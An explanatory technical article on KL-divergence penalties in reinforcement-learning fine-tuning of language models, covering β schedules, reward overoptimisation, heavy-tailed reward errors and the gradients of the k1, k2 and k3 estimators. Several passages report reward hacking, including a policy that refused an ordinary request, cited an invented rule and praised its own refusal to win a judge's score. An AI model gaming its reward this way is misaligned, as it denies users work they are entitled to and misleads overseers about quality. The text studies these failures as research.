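A schedule changes β at set times. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained models at JPMorganChase to answer questions by writing and testing database queries. They set β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero after that. After step 80 the objective no longer contains the reference model, so the early penalty can affect the result only through its influence on the first 80 steps. Such a schedule is meant to keep the policy trying varied approaches while it is still learning which ones work.

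### Penalties and limits have the same optima

Suppose a team wants an expected reward of at least R and, among all the policies that achieve it, the one closest to the reference model:

minimise KL(π ‖ ρ) subject to E[ r(x, y) ] ≥ R.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price λ on falling short of the floor. This price is the *Lagrange multiplier*. The team then minimises

KL(π ‖ ρ) − λ · ( E[r] − R ) = −λ · ( E[r] − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ ρ) ) + λ · R.

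The large bracket on the right is the penalised objective J with β = 1/λ, and the last term is a constant. Minimising the expression therefore means maximising J, and the solution is the familiar target distribution, ρ · exp(λr) / Z. *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) states this result for a floor R equal to the reward that the penalised optimum attains. The same steps work for maximising E[r] under a hard limit on divergence, KL(π ‖ ρ) ≤ K, except that the multiplier is then β itself.

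In the earlier four-response example, requiring an expected reward of at least 1.35 gives the β = 1 target, which has a divergence of 0.32 nats. Limiting the divergence to 1.47 nats gives the β = 0.25 target. Anywhere along this family, a small increase in divergence raises the expected reward by β per nat. Between the two targets, the increase averages 0.54 per nat, which lies between 0.25 and 1 as it should.

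Some reward floors and KL limits have no matching β. A floor of 0.60 changes nothing, because the reference model already earns 0.70, and no policy can meet a floor above 2. A limit of 2 nats is too loose to determine a single policy, because it allows both the policy that always answers C, at 1.90 nats, and many mixtures of C and D that earn the same reward.

A KL penalty and a KL limit can give the same optimal policy, but they respond differently when the reward scale changes. If a team doubles every reward, the best policy under a KL limit stays the same, but a run with a fixed β behaves as if the team had halved β. A limit is therefore easier to carry over from one reward model to another. A limit on the average KL over prompts corresponds to one β for all prompts, and lets the policy diverge most on the prompts where divergence raises reward most. A separate limit for each prompt implies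 a separate β for each.

Ordinary gradient training can't impose a hard limit on KL divergence exactly. Teams approximate one with a controller that adjusts the penalty, or save checkpoints and keep the last one below the limit. A run stopped early usually gets a lower reward than the best possible policy at the same divergence, because training has only begun to approach the optimum.

Pan and colleagues also combine a floor on reward with a limit on divergence, and look for the policy with the most varied output that satisfies both. They set each bound at the value that the penalised optimum attains. Only that optimum reaches the floor without exceeding the limit, so a team that wants more varied output would have to loosen at least one of the bounds.

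### Why published values are hard to compare

A β of 0.01 can be strong in one run and negligible in another, partly because reward scales differ. Kakkar and colleagues sum several programmatic checks into a reward of at most 3.8, of which 2.0 depends on the query returning the right rows. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge's score from 0 to 9. In the small-scale experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026), the reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

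The training algorithm may then change the scale again. The original form of GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, σ. If the KL penalty is not divided by σ too, the update balances reward against divergence as if the coefficient were β · σ. For a pass/fail reward, σ is 0.5 on a prompt where half the responses pass and about 0.1 on a prompt where 1% pass, so a β of 0.04 acts like 0.02 on the first prompt and about 0.004 on the second. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out the division, so its β is in the units of the reward model.

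The total penalty also depends on whether the code sums or averages the log-ratios over tokens. For a response of 1,000 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.01 nats per token, summing gives 10 nats, so β = 0.05 subtracts 0.5 from the reward. Averaging gives 0.01 nats, so the same β subtracts 0.0005.

| Run | Task | Reward | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ono and colleagues, Pythia 1B | Summaries of Reddit posts | Learned reward model | 0.01 |
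| Ono and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Summaries of Reddit posts | Learned reward model | 0.1 |
| Pan and colleagues | General instructions | Preference pairs, trained with DPO | 0.01 |
| Liu and colleagues | General instructions | Judge, 0 to 9 | 0 by default; tested up to 0.1 |
| Ackermann and colleagues | School mathematics | Rule, or judge from 1 to 5 | 0.05 |
| Kakkar and colleagues | Database queries | Programmatic checks, up to 3.8 | 0.005, then 0.001, then 0 |
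| DeepSeek, R1-Zero | Reasoning problems | Rules | 0.001, with reference resets |
| NVIDIA, *Scaling Up RL* | Mathematics, code and logic | Mostly programmatic | 0.0001, with reference resets |
| Kaddour, small networks | Transforming short sequences | Exact match | 0.04, measured from the policy that wrote the batch |
| Kaddour, models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters | School mathematics | Exact match | 0.001 |

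The nonzero values span a factor of a thousand. They tend to be lower for programmatic rewards, but the table doesn't show how much weaker those penalties were in effect. Even within one study, a good value for one model may not suit another. Ono and colleagues used the same task and algorithm for Pythia 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but the values they chose from their sweeps differed by a factor of ten. Each model had its own reward model, and the two reward models could differ in scale and accuracy.

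It is more useful to compare the deduction, β times the divergence, with the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. At β = 0.001, a policy 100 nats from the reference model loses 0.1 in reward. This is small beside a pass/fail reward, so the penalty would barely discourage such a change if it turned failures into passes. Over a 5,000-token solution, 100 nats is only 0.02 nats per token.

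### How true reward changes with divergence

Ideally, a team would choose β from a curve of true reward against divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels for every policy would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. Ackermann and colleagues later used the same design to test reference resets.

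Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and count true reward from zero at the start. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted their measurements:

for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d · ( a − b · ln d )

for best-of-n sampling, R(d) = d · ( a − b · d )

Best-of-n draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy reward model, and b is unrelated to the KL coefficient. In both formulas, the first term is the gain from optimisation and the second is the growing loss caused by the proxy's errors.

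The first curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where its slope is zero. The true reward returns to its starting level when d is e times that value, so the divergence there is e², or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak. The curve is fairly flat near the peak. The policy has 95% of the maximum gain at half the best divergence and 92% at twice the best divergence. If the formula holds for a given task, a team only needs to find the best divergence approximately.

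Gao and colleagues also trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but didn't measurably improve the true reward. It acted much like stopping the run earlier, although they warned that this finding might be sensitive to their settings. If that finding holds, changing β changes where a run ends up on the curve of true reward against divergence, but doesn't raise the curve.

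### Sweeps with learned rewards

In experiments with Pythia 1B, Ono and colleagues tried KL coefficients (β) of 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, using a reward model of 8 billion parameters to stand in for true reward. Larger coefficients kept the policy closer to the supervised model, but also kept it from exploring better summaries. At β = 0.001, true reward collapsed. A coefficient of 0.01 gave the best final result, but true reward still peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats and then fell. The policy's summaries beat the human-written ones in 15.7% of comparisons before reinforcement learning, 55.8% at the best point in training and 21.0% at the end.

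Even with the best fixed β in the sweep, the model lost most of what it had gained in training. A divergence limit of around 100 nats would have preserved much more of that gain, but choosing the limit required scores from a second, better reward model, because the proxy reward kept rising throughout.

Improving the reward signal helped more than adjusting β alone. During the run, the proxy reward model, trained on one comparison per prompt, agreed with the larger one on an average of only 53% of pairs, close to chance. Training the proxy on five times as many comparisons and retuning β gave a final win rate of 63%. Ono and colleagues' own method also helped. It gives a response less weight when a small change to the proxy's last layer would move the response's score across the group average, and it can even reverse the update for the least reliable responses. At β = 0.01 this method finished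 with a win rate of 60.0%, but at β = 0.001 it collapsed too, so it still needed a strong enough KL penalty.

Liu and colleagues found a case in which the penalty seemed to make little difference. They used scores from a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to fine-tune Qwen3-14B as a non-reasoning judge, which gave a score without first writing out an analysis. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B against this judge with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, and evaluated the resulting policies with gpt-oss-120b. At every value, the policy showed similar reward hacking, with high scores from the Qwen judge and falling scores from gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues note that this agrees with what Gao and colleagues found.

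A large enough β must prevent reward hacking, because it keeps the policy where it started. The result could therefore mean that all the tested values were too weak for this reward scale, or that the judge's errors were so easy to reach that any penalty weak enough to let the policy improve also let it exploit them. A team can tell which by plotting the independent score against divergence for each β. If the score rises before it falls, a stronger penalty or an earlier stop could help. If it falls almost from the start, the judge needs replacing.

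When Liu and colleagues replaced the judge with smaller Qwen3 models that reasoned before scoring, the policies scored very well under gpt-oss-120b. But many of the winning responses were fraudulent. The policy refused an ordinary request, cited an invented rule against it, and added a note praising the refusal. Such a policy also scored 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. So the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, did not reliably measure true reward either, and the same problem could arise in any experiment that uses one model as the standard for another.

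### Sweeps with programmatic rewards

The evidence on the KL penalty looks inconsistent when a program checks the result. Kakkar and colleagues saw a benefit when they trained a small Gemma 4 model twice, once with their decreasing schedule and once with β = 0 throughout. They tracked the model's *entropy*, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Without the penalty, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10, mostly within 40 steps, and accuracy then stalled. With the schedule, entropy fell to 0.20, the model kept improving past step 100, and its final accuracy was about two percentage points higher. The difference may be partly luck, because they compared only two runs. They also used the schedule for the 31-billion-parameter model, which started with an entropy of only 0.17, but didn't report a matching run without it.

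Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, found no noticeable effect from a KL penalty when they trained Qwen3 models to play Twenty Questions, in which the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify a secret word. The reward combined success at the end with credit for each question that made the model assign more probability to the right word. Success on the training words rose in much the same way with and without the penalty, but this measure wouldn't reveal a loss of other abilities. The researchers trained the models through low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and this may have limited how much the models could change in either case.

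Kaddour saw training collapse without the KL term. These experiments used tiny transformers that learned from scratch to transform sequences of 7 to 10 symbols, with a reward only if the whole output was right. The table shows the percentage of sequences with any mistake after training with GRPO.

| Sequence length | With KL term | Without KL term |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5 | 66.6 |
| 8 | 27.6 | 92.5 |
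| 9 | 30.0 | over 95 |
| 10 | 50.4 | over 95 |

Unlike the others, this KL term limited the size of each step, as clipping does, and didn't keep the policy near a fixed starting point. A network trained from scratch has no useful earlier model to stay close to, so Kaddour measured divergence from the policy that had just generated the batch. The code then updated the network several times on that batch. As the weights changed, the samples became out of date, and the KL term pulled the policy back towards the version that had generated them.

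Another of Kaddour's tests supports this reading. In some groups, every response earned the same reward, so the scores favored none of them and only the KL term remained. Removing these groups from the loss raised the error rate from 6.3% to 29.7%, apparently because they had been steadying the repeated updates. Kakkar and colleagues discarded such groups to save computation without any reported harm, but they updated their model only once on each batch.

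DeepSeek set the strength of the KL penalty by domain when it trained its V3.2 model on reasoning, agentic tasks and general conversation in one stage of reinforcement learning. It found that different domains benefited from different strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty, or none, could give better results. It used rules to check the reasoning and agentic tasks, and a reward model to grade general responses against criteria written for each prompt. A team that mixes domains can use a stronger penalty only where the score is easier to exploit.

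These results are consistent if the penalty's effect depends on what would go wrong without it. With a learned score, the policy may hack the reward, and a penalty helps only if true reward rises for a while before errors in the score drive it down. An accurate check leaves less to exploit, but a policy can still settle too early on one way of solving problems, as the small Gemma model did. When a run reuses old samples, the updates can become unstable, and a penalty measured from the latest policy addresses that. If none of these problems is severe, as in the Twenty Questions runs, removing the penalty may change little. A result about the KL term therefore transfers only to runs with the same problem, which can't be identified from final accuracy alone.

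### When reward errors have heavy tails

The experiments don't show whether a small enough divergence can guarantee safety from a flawed reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can't when the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors become rare only slowly as their size increases.

The reason is that KL divergence charges little for a small probability of something very unusual. Imagine that under the reference model, the chance of a reward error above t is 1/t². One response in a million then has an error above 1,000, and the average error among those responses is 2,000. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises its expected reward by about 20. Its divergence is only about

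0.01 · ln(10,000) + 0.99 · ln(0.99) = 0.08 nats.

The policy can gain more by favoring still rarer responses. If it puts the same 1% of its probability on responses with errors above a million, which occur once in a trillion samples from the reference model, the expected reward rises by about 20,000 at a divergence of 0.22 nats. The gain grows in proportion to the error, while the divergence grows only with its logarithm, so for any positive β, a large enough error raises the expected reward by more than the KL penalty. In the earlier derivation, this means that Z is infinite and the target distribution doesn't exist. If the errors are also unrelated to quality, the policy can reach an enormous proxy reward while its responses are no better on average than the reference model's.

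When errors are *light-tailed*, the chance of an error above t falls at least exponentially as t grows. Suppose that this chance is e^(−t). The one in a million responses with the largest errors then have an average error of about 15, and producing them 1% of the time adds only 0.14 to the expected reward for the same KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty leads to higher and higher true reward. They also searched open reward models for high-scoring sequences of tokens, and the scores were consistent with light tails. The catastrophe is thus more a possibility for future rewards than an explanation of the failures researchers have observed so far.

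More recent experiments support this distinction. If a judge scores from 0 to 9, its error can't have a heavy tail, because it can't exceed 9. Shifting 1% of the probability to the judge's worst mistakes can raise the expected score by at most 0.09. Bounding the reward therefore deals with heavy tails more directly than any choice of β. Yet Liu and colleagues saw severe reward hacking with such a judge. Their policies could learn to produce moderately overrated responses most of the time, which raises the expected score without any rare, enormous scores. Light tails offer little protection when the error depends on the kind of response and the policy can produce that kind often.

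A bound in Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, shows how much a divergence limit can promise when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let L be the reward model's mean squared error on its training data. Then

| expected proxy reward − expected true reward | ≤ C · √L.

If the reward model was trained on the reference model's responses to the same prompts, C² is the average of π(y|x)/ρ(y|x) over the policy's responses. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, so it gives much less weight to responses where the ratio is largest. In the four-response example, C is 1.32 at the β = 1 target and 2.24 in the limit of small β, so the error is amplified modestly.

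For language models the amplification is far larger, because C is always at least exp(KL/2). At the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for, C is at least 148, so the bound is useful only if the reward model's typical error is below 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. C can be large even when the divergence is small. In the heavy-tailed example, it is about 10 at 0.08 nats. At the divergences that training runs reach, a KL limit gives no practical guarantee about the reward model's errors, so a team has to measure them on the policy's own responses.

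## Estimating the KL penalty and placing it in the training objective

Two training runs with the same reference model and β can still restrain the policy differently. The training code can't compute the exact KL divergence over whole responses, so it uses an estimate from samples. It then either subtracts this estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss, which the optimiser minimises. Some combinations of estimator and placement match the penalised objective, but one doesn't restrain the policy, and another can push it away from the reference model.

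### Why the code has to estimate

The KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, and there are far too many to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 responses of exactly 100 tokens. For any single response, though, the log-ratio is easy to compute, because it is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens:

log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ] = Σ log [ π(token | text so far) / ρ(token | text so far) ].

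Training code therefore works token by token. At each position, it could compare the two models' next-token distributions exactly by summing over the vocabulary, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 4,000-token response would require 400 million probabilities from each model. The result would still be an estimate, because the preceding text is sampled. In *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) propose a Rao–Blackwellised estimator, which calculates part of the average exactly to reduce sampling noise.

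Most recipes look only at the token that the policy actually produced, and put its two probabilities into one of three formulas. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared them in a blog post that many later training recipes relied on. With u = ρ(token)/π(token), they are

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ · (log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u.

The k1 estimator is the log-ratio, so its average over the policy's samples is the KL divergence by definition. It is noisy because it is negative for every token to which the reference model assigns a higher probability than the policy does, although the divergence itself is never negative. The k2 estimator is never negative, but its average is close to the KL divergence only when the two models are similar. The k3 estimator adds u − 1 to k1, where u = ρ/π. This term averages to zero over the policy's samples, since Σ π · (ρ/π) = Σ ρ = 1, so the average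 of k3 is also the KL divergence. The k3 estimator is also never negative, because log u is at most u − 1.

Schulman tested the formulas on two bell curves with different centres. At a true divergence of 0.005, a single k1 sample had a standard deviation 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. Estimating this divergence to within about 10% would take about 40,000 samples with k1 and 200 with k3. At a true divergence of 0.5, the three standard deviations were much closer (2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the true value), and k2's average was 25% too high. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2.

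This doesn't hold in general. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the reference model gives it 0.20, so that u = 10. If all other tokens are treated as a single alternative, with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.80, the true divergence at this position is 0.153 nats.

| | Value on the rare token | Value on the alternative | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −2.30 | 0.20 | 0.153 | 0.35 |
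| k2 | 2.65 | 0.02 | 0.073 | 0.37 |
| k3 | 6.70 | 0.02 | 0.153 | 0.93 |

Here k3 is the noisiest of the three, because u becomes very large when the policy has made a token much rarer than it was. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that k3's variance can be infinite when the two distributions differ enough.

### Why a correct value can give a wrong gradient

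Training uses the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain why. Let k(y) be an estimate whose average over the policy's samples is the KL divergence, so that KL = Σ π(y) · k(y). Both factors depend on the policy's weights. The product rule, together with ∇π = π · ∇log π, gives

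∇KL = E[ k(y) · ∇log π(y) ] + E[ ∇k(y) ].

The term with ∇log π is the *score-function* part, which accounts for how changing the weights changes which responses the policy generates. The term with ∇k is the *path-wise* part, which accounts for how changing the weights changes the estimate for a given response.

Adding k to the loss computes only the path-wise part of the gradient, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed. Subtracting k from the reward computes only the score-function part, because policy-gradient methods treat the reward as a fixed number that multiplies ∇log π. Either placement gives the right gradient only when the part it omits averages to zero.

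For k1, the path-wise part averages to zero. The reference model doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so ∇k1 = ∇log π, and the average of ∇log π is Σ ∇π, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. Putting k1 in the reward omits only this part, so the expected gradient is unaffected. If k1 is in the loss instead, this part is all that remains, and the penalty contributes only noise that doesn't depend on the reference model.

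The k2 estimator has a biased value but gives the correct gradient when it is used in the loss, because its derivative, log(π/ρ) · ∇log π, is k1's score-function part. The derivative of k3 is (1 − u) · ∇log π, which in general differs from the correct gradient.

In every case, the code multiplies ∇log π by a weight. The next table gives the weights for the token in the worked example and its alternative, and the average gradient with respect to the token's log-odds. The true gradient is −0.049. It is negative because making the token more likely would bring the policy closer to the reference model.

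| Estimator and placement | Weight on the rare token | Weight on the alternative | Average gradient | Average effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −2.30 | 0.20 | −0.049 | Towards the reference |
| k2 in the loss | −2.30 | 0.20 | −0.049 | Towards the reference |
| k3 in the loss | −9 | 0.18 | −0.180 | Towards the reference, more strongly |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |
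| k2 in the reward | 2.65 | 0.02 | 0.052 | Away from the reference |
| k3 in the reward | 6.70 | 0.02 | 0.131 | Away from the reference |

The last two rows show the problem with adding a penalty that is never negative to the reward. The policy already produces the token too rarely, and the penalty is largest on that token, so training makes it rarer still. This increases both u and the penalty.

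Using k3 in both places corrects the gradient. The two weights on the rare token, −9 and 6.70, add up to −2.30, the same as for k1 in the reward. This works because k3's average is the KL divergence. It would not work for k2, whose average is a different quantity.

### What k3 in the loss optimises

GRPO puts k3 in the loss, a choice that DeepSeek-R1 made widespread. According to Liu and colleagues, the original justification was that k3 is an unbiased estimator, which is true of its value but not of its gradient. Tang and Munos call the resulting restraint incidental because it comes entirely from the optional term u − 1. Multiplying that term by any constant multiplies the restraint by the same constant without changing the average value of k3.

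The average gradient in the table, −0.180, is the gradient of the forward KL divergence. For a response of one token, a run with k3 in the loss is therefore maximising the expected reward minus β times the forward KL, and its best policy is

π(y) = β · ρ(y) / (c − r(y)),

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. The earlier four-response example shows how this differs from the usual target distribution.

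| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reverse KL, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Forward KL, β = 1 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.729 | 0.243 |
| Forward KL, β = 0.25 | 0.061 | 0.071 | 0.651 | 0.217 |

The two targets are similar under a strong penalty. Under a weak penalty, the forward-KL target keeps about 6% of the probability on the worthless response A, compared with 0.1% for the reverse-KL target.

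For longer responses, the correspondence holds only token by token. The code compares the two models on text generated by the policy, whereas a forward KL over whole responses would need text generated by the reference model. Tang and Munos show that the combined gradient is not the gradient of any standard divergence between distributions over whole responses.

The weight 1 − u also differs greatly in size between increases and decreases in a token's probability. When the policy makes a token 1,000 times more likely than the reference model does, the correct weight is ln(1,000) = 6.9, but k3's is 0.999, and it never exceeds 1. When the policy makes a token 1,000 times less likely, the correct weight is −6.9, but k3's is −999. Liu and colleagues note that k3 in the loss is therefore weak against tokens that the policy has come to overuse, and can cause explosive updates on tokens that it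 has almost stopped using. Reward hacking often involves overuse, such as the unnecessary brackets and made-up tags in the earlier mathematics experiment, so k3 is weak in the cases where a penalty would be most useful.

Tang and Munos tested whether these differences matter in practice. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on the MATH dataset of competition problems, rewarding answers that matched the solution. With β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient reached similar rewards at similar divergences. They then removed the reward and trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters by minimising the KL divergence alone. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 in the loss reduced it only slightly. The choice thus seems to matter mainly when the model being trained is far from the reference model. Long training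 runs on reasoning problems can move a model far from its reference, but Tang and Munos left those for later work.

### Four configurations in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They tested k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, but not k2. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fully on-policy on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with the starting model as the reference and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

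| Configuration | Gradient of the reverse KL | Outcome on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Biased, zero on average | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Biased, a token-level forward KL | Stable |

The training results are consistent with the gradients. When training with k1 in the loss remained stable, the model performed much as it did with no penalty, as expected if the term added only noise. Llama was more sensitive to this noise than Qwen, and its training was unstable at every β except 0.1. Shah and colleagues suggest that k3 in the loss is stable because it still minimises a divergence at each token, though not the one in the stated objective.

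They then compared the two stable configurations on new problems, using two sets of mathematics problems as in-domain tests and college-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology as out-of-domain tests. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored higher with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, on average by 6.21% in domain and 19.06% out of domain. For Llama the pattern was reversed, with gains of 15.94% in domain and 3.65% out of domain. These are relative improvements, so a rise from 50% to 53.1% correct would count as 6.2%.

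A shorter run with β = 0.1 also used each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which makes the gradient unbiased. Both versions scored higher than k3 in the loss alone. k1 in the reward alone gave the best mathematics scores, and k3 in both the reward and the loss gave the best science scores.

The evidence for k1 in the reward is good, but the size of the gain is less certain than the percentages make it look. The comparison uses the same β for both configurations, but that β doesn't restrain the policy equally in both. Larger values of β lowered the scores, and in a further experiment, in which a Qwen3 model predicted the inputs and outputs of code, training without a penalty did best, so some of the gain could come from weaker restraint. The policy trained with k3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference model in forward KL, but the one trained with k1 in the reward had lower entropy.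 Shah and colleagues don't think these measurements explain the gap. Comparing the two configurations at equal divergence from the reference model would help to settle whether weaker restraint contributes to the gain.

They also tested asynchronous training, in which the samples come from a policy several updates old. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the Countdown number puzzle at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 with β = 0.005, and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10. Training was unstable with no penalty, with k1 in the loss, or with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward again gave better final scores on MATH and the related tests.

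### Penalties for what comes later

Even with the correct gradient for each token, a penalty in the loss also ignores how an early token affects divergence later in the text. For example, a policy's first token might be as likely as under the reference model but lead to 50 tokens with a log-ratio of 0.1 each. The first token then leads to 5 nats of divergence, but a loss that treats each token separately gives it a weight of zero.

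The full gradient weights each token by the sum of the log-ratios from that position to the end of the response. Earlier log-ratios drop out because a token can't affect what came before it. Putting k1 in the reward can include the later terms, since the penalty for the whole response then affects every token. In the distillation experiment by Tang and Munos, gradients that included the later terms reduced the divergence faster than the best token-by-token loss, and reducing the noise in these gradients sped this up further.

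However, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that training collapsed when they put k1 in the reward, subtracting the KL penalty before GRPO's usual normalisation. This happened with all three Qwen3 base models they trained on mathematics problems, which had 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters.

They attribute this to the normalisation. When the penalty is already in the scores, it changes both the group average and the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. For example, suppose all four responses in a group are correct, their total log-ratios are 4, 6, 8 and 10 nats, and β = 0.001. Their rewards are 0.996, 0.994, 0.992 and 0.990, which become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 after normalisation. With β = 0.1 the normalised scores would be the same, because β cancels. A penalty that should be tiny therefore affects the scores in this group as strongly as the difference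 between right and wrong answers would in a mixed group.

This probably explains why the two studies disagree. Shah and colleagues used algorithms that subtract a group average but don't divide by the standard deviation, so β still set the penalty's weight relative to the reward. Yao and colleagues recommend normalising the task reward alone and then subtracting β times the sum of the current and later log-ratios from each token's score. This correction has a sound derivation, but its benefit so far depends on the model. They measured pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct, on the 2025 AIME competition. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 45.2% with their method and 22.0% with a KL term in the loss, while the 4-billion-parameter model scored 42.2% with their method and 50.9% with the KL term in the loss.

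### Samples from an older policy

All three estimators assume that the policy being trained produced the samples. PyTorch's documentation page for *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that for tokens from any other source, k3 is still non-negative but no longer estimates either KL divergence. This is common because teams often make several updates from one batch of responses.

The standard correction is an *importance weight*, w = π(token)/μ(token), where π is the current policy and μ is the policy that generated the sample. It weights each token by how much more or less likely π is to produce it than μ was. GRPO applies this weight to the reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, showed that GRPO's KL term leaves it out, and proposed multiplying k3 by w. When the penalty is part of the reward,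 the weight that PPO and GRPO apply to the reward covers the penalty too.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adopted the same correction. On the worked token, suppose the sampling policy's probability was 0.10, while the current policy's is 0.02 and the reference model's 0.20. Then w = 0.2. Without the correction, the weight on ∇log π is 1 − 10 = −9, or −10 if one counts only the part that comes from the ratio u. With it, differentiating w · k3 gives

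w · k3 + w · (1 − u) = w · (6.70 − 9) = 0.2 · (−2.30) = −0.46.

So the size of the weight falls from 9 or 10 to about 0.46. The importance weight accounts for only part of the change. The rest comes from differentiating w, which depends on the policy, and this restores the missing score-function term. The correction therefore also repairs k3 when the samples are fresh and w equals 1. If the code treats w as a constant, the weight is 0.2 · (−9) = −1.8, and the penalty is still a forward KL.

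The corrected weight also stays small as a token becomes rarer. If the current policy's probability falls to 0.002, plain k3 gives a weight of −99, while the corrected version gives −0.09. According to DeepSeek, the large weights of plain k3 cause noisy updates that accumulate, lower the quality of later samples and destabilise training. DeepSeek introduced the correction alongside several other stabilising changes, including one that ignores low-scoring responses when the policy has moved too far from the version that generated them, so the model's results don't isolate the correction's effect.

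The same caution applies to Zhang and colleagues' results. Their method beat DAPO by up to six percentage points on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and in a run with longer responses it reached 52% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 47% for the official Qwen3-4B-Instruct model. But the method also changed how importance weights are clipped, and it updated the reference model during training.

Token-level weights don't make the penalty over whole responses exact, because the older policy also generated the text before each token. An exact correction would multiply the ratios along the response, but this product is extremely noisy. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the current policy, the product is about 21,000. Shah and colleagues note that all four configurations they tested are biased with stale samples, so the choice among them depends on how well they work in practice.

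### Cases that favour k2

With fresh samples, k2 in the loss has the same average gradient as k1 in the reward. Liu and colleagues proved this by treating the whole response as one action, and they recommend both. When the code applies k2 to each token separately, it leaves out each token's effect on later ones, as any token-by-token loss does. k2 is attractive in practice mainly because it keeps the penalty separate from the reward, so GRPO's normalisation can't distort it. Liu and colleagues note that ProRL, NVIDIA's method that resets the reference model, uses k2 in the loss.

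The clearest experiment in favour of k2 is in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025). Ou, Han and colleagues trained diffusion language models, which write a whole response by gradually filling in masked tokens instead of working from left to right. These models don't provide a probability for each token given the text before it, so the researchers estimated the log-probability of the whole response and computed the penalty from that. On Sudoku puzzles, training with k1 fluctuated sharply and then collapsed, while the reward stayed low with k3. The reward rose steadily with k2 and ended highest.

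k3 fails in this setting because it grows in proportion to u. A response that is 20 nats less likely under the policy than under the reference model has u = e^20, or about 485 million. For the same response, k2 is only 200, and its weight on the gradient is −20. This argument applies to any penalty computed on whole responses, but it matters much less for ordinary models that compute k3 one token at a time.

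Squared log-ratios are also worth considering when samples are stale. Tang and Munos cite earlier results showing that, when samples come from a different policy, the average squared log-ratio over whole responses is the only such penalty that leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

### What to look for in a training library

A setting called "KL coefficient" doesn't identify the penalty. The configuration or code should also show which estimator the library uses and where it puts the result. Shah and colleagues list the settings that select k1 in the reward in three popular libraries:

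| Library | Settings for k1 in the reward |
|---|---|
| VeRL | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | `kl_estimator="k1"`, with `use_kl_loss` left unset |
| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"`, `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` |

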